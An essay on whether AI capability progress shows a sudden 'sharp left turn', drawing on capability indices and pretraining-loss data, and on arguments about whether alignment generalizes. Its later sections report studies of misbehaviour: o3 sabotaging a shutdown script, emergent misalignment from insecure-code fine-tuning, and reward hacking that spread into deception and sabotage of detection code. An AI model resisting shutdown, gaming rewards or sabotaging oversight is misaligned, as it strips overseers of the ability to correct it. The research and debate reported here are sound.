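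Epoch AI tested six recent models on its own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. When people graded the models' work against that standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Yet the two models are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so the general factor that the index measures left out something important about research.

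The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These are mostly failures of what Byrnes calls discernment. They occurred in the same generation of models that was settling famous conjectures using Lean to reject bad proofs.

Unevenness doesn't refute claim 1a by itself, because abilities can start at different levels and still rise together. OpenAI's figures would be a better test of the claim if they showed how much each kind of task had improved since March.

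### How the capability indices work

To look for a jump, researchers need a measure that lasts longer than a single benchmark, since models go from failing most benchmarks to nearly perfect scores within a few years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines nearly 40 of them. It gives each model an ability θ and each benchmark a difficulty *b* and a slope *a*, then chooses the values that best fit all the scores. The underlying model is

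expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent on it. The units for ability and difficulty are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it warns that only relative changes in the trend's slope are meaningful.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures capability in a more natural unit, time. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. When Epoch launched its index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so a straight line on the index can mean exponential growth in the length of tasks that models can complete.

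ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much these figures depend on uncertain estimates of how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But if the estimates were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as individual people's times differ, the time horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The speed of progress is therefore better established than any model's time horizon.

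### Breaks in the trend

The best-documented acceleration came in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models that September, compared with six points a year for other models. If five points still corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon, the horizon's growth would rise from about 2.3-fold a year to sevenfold. Performance also made a one-off jump when the reasoning models arrived.

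This is the closest thing to claim 1b in the public record, but developers caused it by changing how they trained models. Progress then followed another roughly straight line instead of accelerating, as it would in a runaway chain reaction.

In a comment on the forum LessWrong (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*), nostalgebraist pointed out that the 2024 acceleration was mostly OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's rate of progress doubled similarly about a year later, in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have scaled up reasoning training later. People attributed the later speedup to AI agents helping with AI development, but if that were a new source of acceleration, the industry's best scores should have sped up twice and now be rising four times as fast as originally. Instead, each company's progress sped up once, by about a factor of two.

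METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted the chart METR did publish and found that it fits a jump at the Mythos models followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. METR's assessment rejects a jump alone as the explanation.

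Mythos Preview is the best candidate for a jump at a single release. Anthropic's models up to Claude Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6 points a year on the company's version of the index, and Mythos Preview landed 5.8 points above that line. By Grace's measure, this is a discontinuity of about five months of progress at the earlier rate. The next model, Opus 4.7, scored within about a point of the old line. Mythos models are larger than Opus models, so size may account for much of the difference.

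*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considered what would follow if the jump marked a new pace, with the time horizon doubling every month. Seven more doublings from 87 hours would give about 11,000 hours by the end of 2026, or more than five years of full-time work. The essay described this as unlikely, and it hasn't happened. In October, OpenAI's agents were still failing more than half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks.

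### A break in one measure but not in others

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, before any reinforcement learning. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

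This looks like the sort of break that claim 1b predicts, but the capability indices show no matching change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarizes a possible explanation from METR. Models also differ in how well they use long answers, and getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while barely changing the loss. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in this way before 2026, and mainly in prediction since then.

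Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with his company's own loss curve, which also steepened in 2026, though less clearly. He stressed that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on his article, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
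| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points on the index. GPT-4.5 predicts text best but scores below both reasoning models. The acceleration of 2024 was not visible in the loss, nor was the break of 2026 visible in the index.

The break in loss may also have an ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) writes that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. If it then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and had plenty of unused computing power, the loss would drop sharply without any change in how AI progress works. The overhang would then have built up in the company's research programme rather than inside a model. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact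 of measurement, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

### Smooth lines and surprising releases

A smooth index can hide a jump because it combines many tests. If a model's score on one of 40 benchmarks suddenly rose from 10 to 70 percent, the average would rise by only 1.5 points. An ability that no benchmark tests wouldn't change the index at all.

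The index can also rise steadily while success at a particular task changes very fast. For a task with a slope of 1 in the formula, a model five points below the task's difficulty succeeds 0.7 percent of the time, and a model five points above it succeeds 99.3 percent. At 14 points a year, the index covers those ten points in less than nine months.

A model's progress can look very different on a test of software attacks than on the index. Anthropic tested whether its models could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. On the index, Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of schedule.

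Matrix multiplication is a more extreme case. The best known exponent fell from 2.376 in 1990 to 2.371 in 2024, and at that pace reaching 2.25 would have taken many centuries. OpenAI's system reached it in the autumn of 2026, though the capability indices showed no break in trend at the time. A mathematical problem stays unsolved until someone has the last necessary idea, so a solver that improves gradually still produces results in jumps.

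A release can astonish people without being a jump in ability. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote that incremental improvements in GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 had crossed "an invisible capability line", making much harder coding problems solvable. A release can also surprise people because the company kept earlier versions private. If a laboratory improves its models every month but releases one only every eight months, the public sees eight months of progress at once.

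### Two readings of the record

One reading of these results is that no sharp left turn has occurred and progress is continuous. Models get better where developers train them and can check the results, and each change of speed follows a change in training methods or investment. On this view, weak areas such as research judgment should improve over several releases as developers learn to train models for them. The gap between models' performance on checkable and uncheckable work should shrink slowly, and any further break in the trend should have an identifiable cause, such as a larger model or a new training method. Models' skill at choosing the next research step fits this view so far, since it improved over several months and several new models.

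The other reading is that these systems haven't yet reached the threshold. They have enormous knowledge and skill but lack something, perhaps discernment or the ability to accumulate what they learn. When a system gets the missing piece, it should improve quickly across largely unrelated fields, including those where nobody trained it and software can't grade its work. Its abilities should also become more even, because the same deficiency was holding back many different skills. The failings that Epoch AI found in research work fit this reading, but a system halfway through gradual improvement would have them too.

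Before the threshold, the second reading predicts nearly the same observations as the first, so more than four years without a turn is only modest evidence against it. How modest depends on how soon its supporters expected the turn. Suppose someone in June 2022 thought there was a 50 percent chance that a turn was possible and, if it was, a 10 percent chance that it would happen in any given year. Seeing none by December 2026 should lower the 50 percent to about 38 percent. If they had put the yearly chance at 30 percent, it should fall to about 17 percent. Someone who expected the turn only at a level of capability that AI hasn't reached needn't change their estimate at all.

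AI systems have now passed some of these levels, however. Soares didn't name the thresholds that might change his mind, but a system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis has passed many that a reader might have guessed in 2022. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark on OpenAI's loss figures that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. That makes such thresholds hard to name, and it also makes it hard for anyone who expects continuous progress to say which ability the next fall in loss will bring.

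Forecasters could still set up a test to distinguish between the readings before the next large model arrives. They could pick several unrelated kinds of work that software can't grade, such as negotiating a contract, planning a clinical trial and editing a history book, and have experts grade current models' work blind. The developer would have to disclose whether it had trained the new model on similar work. If progress is continuous, the new model should improve about as much as expected for the time since the last release, and most on the kinds of work it was trained on. Several years' worth of improvement in all of them, without such training, would be very hard to reconcile with continuous progress.

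## Why alignment is said to lag behind, and the replies

A system that mastered new fields without training would pose no special danger if its good conduct generalized as far as its skill. People who claim that alignment will fail therefore have to explain why skill would carry over to new situations when good conduct doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that experience corrects a learner's mistakes about facts but not its having the wrong goal.

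### The free parameter

Suppose two AI systems plan deliveries. One's goal is for parcels to reach customers, and the other's is for the scanner to record them as delivered. In training, drivers scan parcels only on the doorstep, so the two systems behave identically and get the same score. If either system believes that a closed bridge is open, its vans arrive late and gradient descent corrects the belief, but nothing corrects the second system's goal. If both later discover how to trigger the scanner from the depot, only the second has a reason to do it.

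Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that reality "hits back" when a system makes wrong predictions or forms them in faulty ways, but not when its goal fits the training cases and goes wrong elsewhere. He also thinks that many different goals survive careful reflection, so clear thinking doesn't lead to any one of them. Soares similarly argues that learners that slide into his capabilities well end up with the same methods, but that what they use those methods for is a "free parameter". He sees no similar well that pulls goals towards what developers want.

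Developers can supply some of the correction themselves. If they add cases in which someone scans parcels at the depot and mark them as failures, training will distinguish the two systems. If each new case ruled out half of the remaining goals, ten cases would reduce 1,000 possibilities to about one. But no number of cases would distinguish two goals that differ only in situations the developers never test.

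Yudkowsky thinks the important differences are of this kind. Developers can't let a dangerous system kill its operators and then penalize it, and some choices arise only when an AI really could overpower them. Human ratings are also unreliable, because a system can earn a good rating by fooling the rater.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* adds that training favours simple solutions, which helps competent behaviour carry over more than aligned behaviour. In the problem it describes, an AI can understand its supervisors and still be misaligned, just as the second delivery system may know that customers want their parcels.

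This argument shows that training can produce unintended goals, but not how often it does. "The parcel arrived" is no more complicated than "the scanner recorded an arrival", so training might well produce the intended goal.

### Reasons to avoid shutdown

Soares also expects the restraint that developers train into a system to break down as the system becomes more capable. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. As Yudkowsky puts it, "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". Corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, therefore conflicts with a conclusion the AI keeps reaching through its own reasoning. Yudkowsky reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would allow shutdown without trying to cause it.

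He illustrates the whole difficulty with the task of putting two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and then doing nothing else. Copying the cells takes great ability, making strawberries instead of something else shows that people can direct the system, and stopping afterwards takes corrigibility.

Experiments give this argument mixed support. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave OpenAI's model o3 some maths problems and warned it that a script would shut it down partway through. The prompt told o3 to allow the shutdown, but o3 sabotaged the script in seven of 100 runs. Researchers at Google DeepMind then examined a model's written reasoning in a similar test and found that the model was mostly trying to finish the problems, or was unsure what its operator wanted. When they told it that accepting shutdown was more important than finishing, the resistance disappeared.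 But Palisade still found some resistance after very explicit instructions.

A wish to finish the task is the motive Yudkowsky describes. But one clear sentence overcame it in DeepMind's test, so the motive was weak in that model.

### Whether people still serve their genes

Soares's main precedent is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on more of their genes, but the apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They couldn't reason about inclusive genetic fitness, so it couldn't have been their motive. Humans can reason about it, yet they invented condoms and would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of food. Yudkowsky stresses that this break came late and fast. Many of the links between human behaviour and fitness broke at about the same time, because of a burst of technology that included contraception, not because of the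 earlier shift to farming.

Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, counts human evolution as a success for alignment. There are more than 10,000 times as many humans as members of a typical great ape species. He argues that if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find ruins of earlier civilizations that died out that way. The absence of such ruins is weak evidence, though, because no other species is known to have built a civilization.

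Commenters objected that selection increases a gene's share of the population, not its number of copies. A gene that slightly helped its carriers while lowering everyone's birth rate would spread, even if it eventually drove the species extinct. People do badly by this measure, since many knowingly have fewer children than they could. Cannell replied that the exact definition doesn't matter, because humans aren't a failure by any reasonable definition.

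Katja Grace makes a similar case in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, where she calls humans "weirdly aligned with natural selection" in a broad sense. A commenter replied that this supports the prediction that AI will be good at surviving, not that it will do what people tried to train it to do. The same objection applies to Cannell's argument. A capable species with almost any set of desires will probably become numerous, because its members have to be alive to satisfy them.

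### Whether fitness was ever the target

Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, rejects the premise that evolution optimized humans for fitness. He imagines a breeder selecting for light colour among 100 moths, where 60 percent of the colour genes are the light version. The breeder uses all 36 of the lightest moths, three-quarters of the 48 intermediate ones and half of the 16 darkest. The light version then makes up 67.5 percent of the colour genes in the next generation. Biologists can calculate that the light version had a fitness of 45 and the dark version 32.5, but these numbers only measure how strongly the breeder favoured lightness, which was the trait he was selecting for.

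The traits that natural selection favours also keep changing. Peppered moths in England became darker when soot blackened the cities and lighter again when the air cleared. On this view, humans evolved and still have a collection of drives, including desires for sex, children and their children's safety. People had long limited their families by infanticide and neglect, so contraception continued an existing practice. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have smaller families than farmers, for whom children are useful workers. Sotala concludes that an AI trained consistently for one thing might keep to it more reliably than humans, whose drives compete.

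This weakens the claim that humans turned against their original purpose, but not the more modest warning, which Sotala accepts, that a drive can stay the same while its effects change completely. A taste for sugar once led people to ripe fruit and now leads them to fizzy drinks. If developers train a drive to get a certain effect, they can lose that effect even if the AI doesn't change.

Soares answers the critics in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* by separating two claims. The first, which he hopes is uncontroversial, is that people don't literally optimize for fitness. He asks whether you would agree to die if someone would use your atoms to build a machine that spread your genes as effectively as possible. A true fitness maximizer would eagerly accept. He also points out that parents who love their children would probably still love them if the children gave up their genomes and moved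 to silicon.

Soares also claims, second, that an AI that valued goodness only in the way people value genetic fitness would create a bad future. Such an AI would care about several things that usually accompany what we value, as parents care about their children rather than their children's DNA. Soares expects the gap to widen as the AI gets more power to reshape the world, because the best outcomes for two slightly different goals can be very different. The first claim is secure, but the second depends on how hard the AI pushes towards extremes.

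### Trained once or trained afresh

Pope objects that modern humans are the wrong kind of example. A person who grows up in a modern city learns from its food, people and entertainments, using reward systems that evolution supplied, and was not trained in a prehistoric environment first. Ancient and modern humans therefore behave differently because they come from separate training runs on different data. Comparing them reveals little about how one trained system will behave when its surroundings change.

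That is a good objection if the AI's weights stay fixed after training, but a weaker one if the AI keeps learning. In Byrnes's story of the demigod Ev, people kept the drives she gave them, but inventions such as ice cream gave them new things to want. An AI that learned from its own experience for years could change in the same way, even if its developers had designed its rewards carefully.

Pope also expected alignment methods to keep working as AI advanced. In 2023 he listed eight of these methods and 11 recent advances in capability, and predicted that none of the advances would catastrophically interfere with any of the methods. But the advances were things like better training recipes and more efficient hardware use, so they are not a test of what happens when a system develops new ideas by itself.

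Evolution also differs from AI training because early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection couldn't have made them care about it directly. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out, language models learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean from human text, before developers train their conduct. Training has a much better chance of producing a motive based on a concept the model already has.

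### Judging outcomes and producing them

Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that alignment probably generalizes further than capabilities. According to Byrnes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, the main point is that it is usually much easier to work out what people want than how to achieve it. He doesn't know how to make a super-plague, for example, but he certainly knows he is against making one. An AI could therefore learn people's preferences about things nobody can do yet, and ask or act cautiously when unsure.

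This works best when people would recognize the outcome. Most people would reject a plan to make a plague, but they might approve a vaccine project whose 40th step made a plague easier to build. Current models are also weak at judgment. In Epoch AI's tests, they preferred their own work to better human work.

Millidge's argument shows that an AI has plenty of information about what people want. The free-parameter argument is about whether the AI will act on that information, so both could be right.

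### How exact the motives have to be

Much of the pessimistic case assumes that an AI's motives have to be exactly right. Carlsmith criticized this assumption in 2025, when he was about to join Anthropic. He accepts it for a superintelligence that optimizes the far future as hard as it can, agreeing that slightly wrong values would probably make the result almost worthless to people. But he doesn't think developers should build such a system, because even one with perfect values would have reason to take control.

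He would rather have AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power. It would refuse because of the kind of action this is, regardless of how much good might result, just as someone who refuses to lie on principle won't tell one lie today to avoid telling five next week.

Carlsmith thinks such motives can be somewhat strange and still be safe. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The AI is dangerous only if the two differ in a case where it has a real chance to do serious harm. Image classifiers likewise make mistakes no human would make, yet many are reliable enough to use on new pictures.

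The harder an AI searches for ways around its own rules, the less error it can tolerate. Suppose an AI's idea of honesty wrongly accepts one dishonest plan in 1,000. The AI will almost certainly reject any single dishonest plan, but if it searches 10,000 of them for the most profitable one that seems honest, about ten will pass. If dishonest plans also tend to be more profitable than honest ones, it will probably choose one of those ten. Carlsmith recognizes this problem and suggests that developers also limit what the AI can do, so that fewer harmful plans could work.

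The rule also needs the right weight. Suppose an AI subtracts 50 points from its own score for resisting shutdown. It will accept a shutdown that loses 20 points' worth of work, but resist one that loses 90. A penalty of 10,000 points would prevent this, but then even a 1 percent chance that an ordinary action counts as resistance subtracts 100 points on average, so the AI may refuse to do useful work.

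Carlsmith doesn't think these problems are solved, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs to reject power when their drives are alien. He is optimistic mainly about systems of intermediate ability, which could help with alignment research before anyone builds stronger ones. Yudkowsky doubts that this would provide enough safety, arguing in *AGI Ruin* that an AI weak enough to be safe would also be too weak to stop someone else from building a dangerous one.

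### How bad conduct spreads

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, which tested how trained behavior generalizes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user, then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, including the view that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

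The researchers also trained one model on similar insecure code that users had requested for a computer security class, and another on secure code. Neither became broadly misaligned. The models were evidently learning something about the kind of assistant that would write the code, as well as how to write it.

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect in more realistic training. They studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before its tests can fail. They gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks they knew were vulnerable. As the model learned to cheat, it also started to deceive people and cooperate with malicious users, though nobody had trained it to. When they asked it to help write code for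 detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time.

Ordinary safety training fixed the model's behaviour mostly in chats. Changing the training prompt worked better. When the prompt said that reward hacking was acceptable in this setting, so that cheating no longer meant disobeying the developers, the model still cheated on more than 99 percent of tasks, but its broader misalignment fell by 75 to 90 percent.

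### Whether good conduct spreads too

Training a model to write bad code can also change its opinions about ruling the world, which suggests that many of its behaviours depend on a shared representation of character. If training can make that character worse, it should also be able to make it better.

Some direct evidence supports this. In June 2025, researchers at OpenAI found an internal pattern associated with a "toxic persona" that helped control emergent misalignment. A few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour. Qureshi describes related work by Evans on "persona vectors", in which researchers compare examples with and without a trait such as maliciousness. The comparison gives them a way to strengthen or weaken the trait inside the model, though it doesn't fully explain the model's concept of "evil".

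Good examples in pretraining data can also improve alignment. In January 2026 Cameron Tice and colleagues reported pretraining language models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI behaviour. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment scores from 45 to 9 percent. Later training weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

These findings count against Soares's view that nothing like a well exists for alignment. Training seems able to pull a model towards several characters, at least one of which is fairly good. This is less reassuring than a single well would be, because a small mistake in training can also pull the whole model towards a bad character.

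A model that behaves well in training may also be learning a character that behaves badly in other contexts. In December 2025 Betley and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent aims of the Terminator in the later films. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the murderous aims of the original Terminator. Removing bad examples from the data doesn't fully solve the problem either. Qureshi notes that when developers train one model on another's output, subtle patterns in that output can pass on unwanted traits even after the visibly bad material is removed.

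Carlsmith complains that people worried about alignment often treat bad behaviour in new situations as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. The complaint is fair when applied to anyone who cites emergent misalignment in support of Soares. But none of these models spent years developing new ideas and options for themselves, so their behaviour, good or bad, doesn't show what would happen in the situation Soares had in mind.

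### How long a system learns without checks

Byrnes thinks the two sides disagree partly because they picture different amounts of supervision. Optimists imagine an AI that reliably wants to help and can act on that motive in many situations. Pessimists ask whether the motive would last while the AI kept generating, selecting and accumulating ideas, which would repeatedly change its options and its understanding of the world.

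The time between checks matters because small risks add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each round of new ideas has a 1 percent chance of changing the AI's conduct in a way its developers would reject. The chance that nothing has gone wrong is 90 percent after ten rounds, 37 percent after 100, and under 1 percent after 500. Developers who check after every ten rounds can correct most problems while they are small, provided they can still understand what the AI has learned.

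Byrnes agrees that people can keep up with today's models, because people still do much of the choosing and building on ideas. He expects developers to remove people from that process eventually, since an AI that works things out alone is much more useful. He isn't sure how that would affect the AI's motives. It might apply its creativity only to the protein or factory it was working on, or it might also find new ways to satisfy its own drives. He considers the situation neither safe by default nor hopeless, and says the outcome depends on the details of the algorithm and how people train it.

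Even an obedient AI wouldn't be enough for him. Governments already fund research on dangerous viruses whose risks he thinks far exceed the benefits, and an AI that faithfully followed their preferences would help with that research. To talk them out of it, an AI would need good judgment of its own, which it couldn't get just by copying theirs.

Byrnes leans towards pessimism, but mentions one way to avoid predicting the outcome. People already leave the future to their children without knowing what those children will want, and are mostly comfortable with that because they trust human social and moral instincts. Developers could try to give AI similar instincts and accept whatever it came to value, though Byrnes doesn't think current training would produce such an AI by default.
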